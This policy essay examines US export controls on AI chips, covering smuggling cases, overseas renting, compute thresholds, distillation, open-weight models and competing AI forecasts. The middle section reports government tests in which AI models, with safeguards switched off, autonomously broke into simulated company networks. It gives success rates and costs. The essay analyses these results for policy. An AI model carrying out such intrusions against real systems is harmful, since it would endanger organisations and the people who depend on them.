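In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Prosecutors specified the value of the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when it was allegedly $510 million. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced in December that another defendant, Shuwei Shao, had been added. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao allegedly concealed that some orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, including some with military ties. When American inspectors came, the conspirators allegedly showed them replicas of servers that had already left for China.

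A letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Huang argued that diversion was impractical, pointing out that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. That weight is no obstacle to a freight company with false paperwork, and the Soviet Union's propeller mills weighed more than 220 tonnes each.

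In the same month, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

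*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023 and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about Megaspeed, which his letter, relying on a press report, described as a spin-off of 7Road, a company owned by the Chinese government. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted but says the true number could be zero.

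Nvidia's ban did not stop the flow of chips either. According to Stanciuc (2026), Bloomberg traced $787m of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported after the 2025 ban. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company, but it has less control over the server makers and dealers who resell its chips.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Five days later Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That would be the strongest public evidence that leading chips reached China through people connected with Megaspeed, though it doesn't show that these chips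 came from Megaspeed's missing stock.

The December charges also affect Epoch AI's estimate, which treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to have different suppliers. If some Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed, the estimate may count some chips twice.

The American government took about two years to blacklist the company after opening an investigation, partly because of its priorities. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that officials added companies to the blacklist every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none from October 2025 to at least late June 2026. Prosecutors were more active. They charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations and arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling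 More Than $300 Million* (2026). Smaller leaks probably get even less attention. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reported that universities already on the blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips.

### Renting in third countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without breaking any American rule, so there are few court records that could be used to count those chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's total compute is equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

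Subtracting the compute inside China from ChinaTalk's total gives a rough range for renting. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production together came to about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Adding its range for smuggling brings the amount inside the country to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, with a middle value of about 1.9 million. That leaves between almost none and 1.3 million H100s for renting, with a middle value of about 900,000. This estimate assumes that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI counted the same kinds of chips over the same period, so it indicates only the rough scale.

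The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to rent about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. That is about seven times as many as a data centre can now provide to a Chinese customer without a licence. Officials can probably police such deals more easily than smuggling, because the chips stay in a known building and the operator has a contract with the customer.

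### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Sastry and colleagues show that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling every year. In 2024, Epoch AI, which supplied much of the data on this trend, estimated four- to fivefold annual growth for leading models. If compute quadruples every year, a limit set at the size of today's largest training run will be a sixteenth the size of the largest run in two years.

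The threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run went out of date quickly. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report models trained with more than that to the government. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that no publicly known model had reached it. By early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had used several times as much, and BIS had just adopted the same threshold for controlling model weights.

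Weapons designers in the 1990s needed a certain speed for each simulation, but developers of leading AI models have no fixed target. A company restricted to chips below a fixed limit therefore falls further behind as its competitors' chips get faster. The B200 is already at more than seven times the 2022 threshold.

The fixed limit can preserve a lead, but it does much less to keep a buyer from reaching the abilities that worried officials when they set it. Epoch AI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on 757 rented H100s, just under the new limit, would take about five months with 2024 methods. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a year later a company could train an equally good model on the same chips in under two months.

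### Side by side with the earlier goods

| Feature | Machine tools | Supercomputers | Encryption | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials find it? | Each machine is huge, but the Soviet Union used Toshiba's for years before the sale became public | Room-sized machines, yes; desk-sized ones, no | No | Large data centres, yes; single servers, rarely |
| Can suppliers withhold it? | Not ordinary models, which China made itself | Whole machines, yes; clusters of ordinary computers, no | No, since anyone could copy it | New chips mostly, though resellers leak; chips already sold, no |
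| Can officials count it? | The number of machines, but their accuracy only roughly | Poorly, because MTOPS misjudged real speed | No | Chips and TPP, yes, but the total leaves out memory |
| How concentrated is supply? | Firms in a dozen or so countries | Two main countries, then cheap parts everywhere | More than 500 foreign companies by 1999 | One leading foundry, three memory makers and one seller of EUV machines, plus weaker Chinese suppliers |

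AI chips most resemble supercomputers in 1984, before buyers could replace them with clusters of ordinary computers. Linked Huawei chips are the closest substitute today, but they are not ordinary goods, because they come from one Chinese foundry that lacks the best chipmaking machines and they need memory that is hard for Chinese companies to get. CSET found that ordinary server processors have begun to cross the AI threshold. They are still far slower than leading AI chips.

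Leaks matter less for chips than they did for encryption, because nobody can copy a smuggled server. The loss is proportional to the number of servers smuggled, so a control can still have a large effect even if hundreds of thousands of chips get through.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute within its borders at the end of 2025. Before BIS tightened its rules in 2023, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China and the other affected countries. These figures measure different things, and some of the drop reflects how fast American companies were buying. Still, the controls have probably been far more effective at limiting China's total compute than at keeping any single buyer from getting some. A Chinese laboratory can probably rent a few hundred of Nvidia's leading chips or buy them from smugglers, but it would struggle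 to get 100,000 of them in one place.

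## What AI compute is used for, and how much it decides

A laboratory that cannot gather 100,000 leading chips in one place is worse off only if those chips can do something that fewer or older ones cannot. Goodman and colleagues raised the same issue for supercomputers by asking whether any problem of great importance to national security needed a fast computer, and whether the countries that worried the United States had the skills to use one. They could answer from a list of weapons programmes and the computer speed each one used. Nobody can draw up such a list for AI chips, because a laboratory uses them to build a model with general abilities and finds out afterwards what the model can do.

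### How compute turns into ability

Researchers have found that a language model's prediction errors shrink by a roughly constant proportion each time they multiply its training compute by the same factor. Under this pattern, known as a scaling law, each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Chip industry historian Chris Miller traces the 2022 controls to this pattern, according to the Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). Officials on the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

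Epoch AI points out that laboratories also need chips for the experiments they use to decide what to train. They need more and more chips for inference, too. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but it could not say how much of the speed-up came from inference compute, because companies began to use more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

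Training methods matter as well as compute. In 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, by concentrating on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect OpenAI to repeat this with GPT-6.

A rough calculation suggests how much compute decides. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The compute behind notable models has been quadrupling every year. If nothing else mattered, a company with a tenth of the compute would therefore be

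log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years

or about 20 months behind. In fact Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14, as Epoch AI measures it. Better methods, borrowed ideas and talent seem to make up more than half of the shortfall. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving customers, and larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba may have far more compute than those two.

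### What models can now do to a computer network

The clearest evidence that AI models can do work of military value comes from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them without human help. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. A later version finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Models were still getting further as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

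On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder company network that security specialists had reviewed and in which nobody had planted a way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

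AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But it does show a skill that an intelligence agency would want, and that skill is improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months.

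AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general instruction.

The attack itself takes very little compute. At 75 US cents per chip-hour, the average price in India's public scheme, $168 buys 224 chip-hours, a little over a day on one eight-chip server. The attack probably used fewer, because the $168 is based on what OpenAI charges for the model and leading chips cost more than 75 cents an hour to rent. DeepSeek's final training run for V3, a far weaker model than Astra, took about 12,500 times as many chip-hours.

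Hacking of this kind therefore takes a lot of compute to train the model but very little each time someone uses it. A foreign intelligence service that rented Astra from OpenAI would face the safeguards that AISI had switched off. To get the same ability, it would have to train its own model, use a published one, or steal one. Chip controls make training harder but would do little against a thief, who could run a stolen copy on a few servers.

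### Older military problems need little compute

BIS's other reasons for controlling AI chips depend less on leading hardware. The oldest is nuclear weapons design. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency thought that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS, or 10 billion operations a second, would help Chinese designers significantly. AMD's EPYC 9965, an ordinary server processor, has a peak speed of about 18 trillion 64-bit operations a second, 1,800 times as much. Real programs run well below peak speed, but not by anything close to a factor of 1,800. If Chinese designers still lack something, it is more likely to be test data than computing speed.

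A drone that recognises vehicles has to carry its computer, so its designers need a small model and a small chip. Training such an image model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a leading language model. Surveillance is a harder case, because a state that wants to search video from millions of cameras needs many chips, though not necessarily the newest ones.

Most real attackers don't yet need frontier models either. In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not seen a rise in attacks to match the warnings that British, American and allied agencies gave in June, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the agency had seen "a marked rise". The NCSC attributed this largely to freely available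 hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", dealers who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their defences.

### Distillation

A developer short of chips can use distillation to shift part of the work to someone else's chips. A strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the results. The teacher's owner has already paid for the expensive part. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of a single costly query.

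Distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry in China, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models. By 2026, a team that included the food-delivery company Meituan was using GPT-4o to generate plans for groups of AI agents, to teach a small model to organise them.

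An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also played a part. Blaming distillation spares American officials from explaining why chip controls had not kept the gap wider, while Chinese developers would rather take credit for their own engineering. The rough calculation about compute spending can't settle the dispute because it doesn't separate these causes.

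Distillation passes on only selected skills from the teacher model, and the student model still needs chips for training and for every answer it generates. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A student also can't easily learn skills that don't appear in the teacher's answers, so safeguards on a model's hacking skills should make those skills harder to copy this way. But the NCSC's remark about illegal resellers suggests that banning a customer does not always cut off access.

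The borrowing goes both ways, and by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

### A lead measured in months

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so others can use the models without training them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen. In hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but warned that open models might not match the latest jumps in frontier models' abilities.

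Better algorithms lower the barrier further. Epoch AI estimates that they make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, training a model as good as V3 would take about 310,000 chip-hours two years after the original, which a hundred H100s could supply in a little over four months. No licensing officer could reasonably treat an order that small as a threat, so chip controls can't delay the spread of a given ability for long.

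A delay of a few months matters more if abilities arrive in jumps than if they arrive smoothly. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a follower four to seven months behind has a model that can handle cyber tasks about half to a third as long as the leader's can. But SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, with one laboratory jumping ahead through a research advance and the others then working out how to copy it. Events in 2026 fit this pattern. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but by mid-September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra,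 which succeeded in every completed run. At that point, a model a few months behind may have been unable to break into a well-built network that the leading model could break into reliably.

Goodman and colleagues also asked whether a rival has the people to use the compute, and China plainly does. Its laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips that the leading laboratories have. There is much less public evidence about how its armed forces use the models. Countries without strong AI laboratories would gain more from a published model and a few servers to run it than from a shipment of training chips.

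### Who buys the chips

Most of the big buyers of AI compute are ordinary companies. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $230 billion the year before, according to IFP. They rent much of that capacity to other businesses and use the rest for their own search, advertising, shopping and office software. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In China, the 2025 order for 1.3 million H20s came from TikTok's owner ByteDance, the online retailer Alibaba, and Tencent, which runs WeChat. These companies don't publish how much of their compute serves armed forces or intelligence agencies, but their main businesses suggest the share is small.

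A growing share of AI compute goes to running models. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because Epoch AI's index for agents also counts memory and the links between chips, which BIS leaves out of TPP. Officials who watch only TPP will underestimate how much faster a rival can run agents on newer hardware.

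How much the seller loses when exports are denied depends on how scarce the chips are. IFP argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so refusing Chinese orders would free manufacturing capacity for American and allied customers. This is mostly right over a year or two, but Nvidia's losses on the H20 show that it could not turn chips already made for China into ones Americans wanted. Over a longer period, shortages end, and Chinese customers who have learned to work with Huawei's chips may not come back.

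Bans on chip shipments make AI work slower and harder for Chinese buyers. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money "has never been the problem for us", and blamed the bans. The bans matter less for everyday business use. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. A Chinese insurer can sort claims by running such a model on older chips.

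American restrictions can also push customers elsewhere. The Economist found that use of Chinese models tripled while use of American ones rose by two-thirds. Its article *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives Washington's unpredictable rules on access to advanced American models as one reason, though price was probably a bigger one.

### Telling strategic use from ordinary use

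A chip multiplies grids of numbers for a film recommendation and a hacking agent alike, and a data-centre operator can at most guess from electricity use and network traffic which one it is running. Inspectors of exported supercomputers had the same difficulty in the 1990s. IFP tried to infer the use of the 1.3 million H20s from the size of the order. Staying under BIS's supercomputer limit would have meant spreading the chips over hundreds of sites, which companies seldom do because it is inefficient. IFP also noted that Tencent may have trained a large model on H20s, which would have taken at least four months on a cluster within the limit.

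That reasoning is sound, although Tencent may simply have accepted the four months. But it shows only that the buyers were likely to build very large clusters, which a company serving hundreds of millions of people would do anyway.

The table compares some workloads by how much compute they take and how closely the chips have to work together. The chips differ, so the figures indicate scale only.

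| Workload | Chip-hours | Chips that must work together |
|---|---|---|
| One median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy | 224 at most | The few that hold one copy of the model |
| 10,000 such runs | 2.2 million | The same few for each run |
| DeepSeek's final training run for V3 | 2.8 million | 2,048 |
| Sarvam's six-month allocation in India | 18 million | Thousands, for training |
| The 1.3 million H20s running for a year | 11.4 billion | Few, if they only serve customers |

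Ten thousand cyberattacks would take nearly as much compute as training V3, but an attacker could spread them over hundreds of small sites. A group of internet companies uses by far the most compute, so a rule based only on quantity would flag ByteDance and miss the attacker.

At least for training, a limit based on the concentration of compute, such as BIS's limit on rented compute, works much better than a threshold on the individual chip, which applies equally to a games studio and a weapons laboratory. Officials can also compare concentration between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

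Even this line is blurring, because some of the work of building a model, such as reinforcement learning or generating training data, splits into pieces almost as easily as customer service does. A company could do that work in scattered data centres, with some loss of efficiency, and keep a smaller linked cluster for the rest. The more laboratories rely on such methods, the less a limit on linked chips will hold them back.

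### The policy depends on a forecast

Controls on AI chips mainly gain time, so their value depends on what happens in that time. In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article recounted by Brookings, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, or level off for a long period. If it accelerates, they argued, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

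Brookings gave the opposite answer a month later. It said scaling had "hit a wall", with modest gains on a few benchmarks and no breakthroughs. The leading models had become nearly interchangeable, it argued, and Chinese companies were making good ones regardless. Zhipu had built its GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. On this view, President Trump was right to allow sales of the H200, because a strict ban would cost American companies the top end of the world's largest chip market and protect a lead that would not decide anything.

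The claim that AI progress had hit a wall has not held up over the year. Within ten months of February 2026, models went from being unable to finish AISI's 32-step network to finishing a much harder one every time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. The models aren't interchangeable either, since one OpenAI model always solves a task that a slightly older one never can. Brookings' point that Chinese developers were staying close behind has held up much better, and it doesn't depend on progress having stalled.

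At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (November 2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They consider AI to have reached this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

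Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their own model, fitted to that number, gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

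All of this depends heavily on one estimate of one company and a guess about its cause. The group's model had put the chance of the speed-up at less than 4 per cent, which is a reason both to think that AI is moving faster than expected and to trust the model less. The group's forecasts have moved considerably in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their published scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast date at which AI could replace human programmers more than a year earlier.

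If the forecast is right, chips would matter more than ever. A company whose AI does its research can add researchers by running more copies, so a country's stock of chips would set the size of its research workforce. A rival eight months behind might then fall further back every month. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps its weights. Compute would then be one of the last obstacles, because a stolen method is useless without the chips to run it. Even then, more copies might not bring proportionately faster progress. An Epoch AI study from July 2026 argues that the pace could be limited by how hard it is to divide and recombine the work of millions of virtual researchers.

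In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly than its abilities because people and organisations change slowly. AI may find a new drug in a week, for instance, but the clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they compared AI with electricity and the Internet.

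Their tests also give evidence against the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced on open-ended research questions. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's real work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that score highest on its general index. These tests measure the models of 2026, while the forecast depends on how fast models are improving. But they show that models do much better on tasks that a computer can mark, such as breaking into a network, than on tasks that need judgement.

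If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a lead of several months matters much less, because a rival's factories and armed forces would need those months, and years more, to learn to use what they already had. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to stay widely available whatever governments do, so they would put more effort into resilience, the ability of hospitals, banks and power companies to withstand attacks. The NCSC's finding that attackers were still using familiar weaknesses supports that advice for now.

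The American government has not chosen between these forecasts. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). That is Sullivan's premise, and it is hard to reconcile with selling China the H200. A cautious official might reason that overly loose controls are the worse mistake. If the fast forecast is right, nobody can take back the chips already sold, and an H200 sold in 2026 will probably still be running in 2028. If controls are too tight and AI's effects arrive slowly, American companies lose sales and Chinese chipmakers gain customers, but officials can still relax the rules later. That argument weakens with each year the fast forecast fails to come true, because lost customers are also hard to win back.
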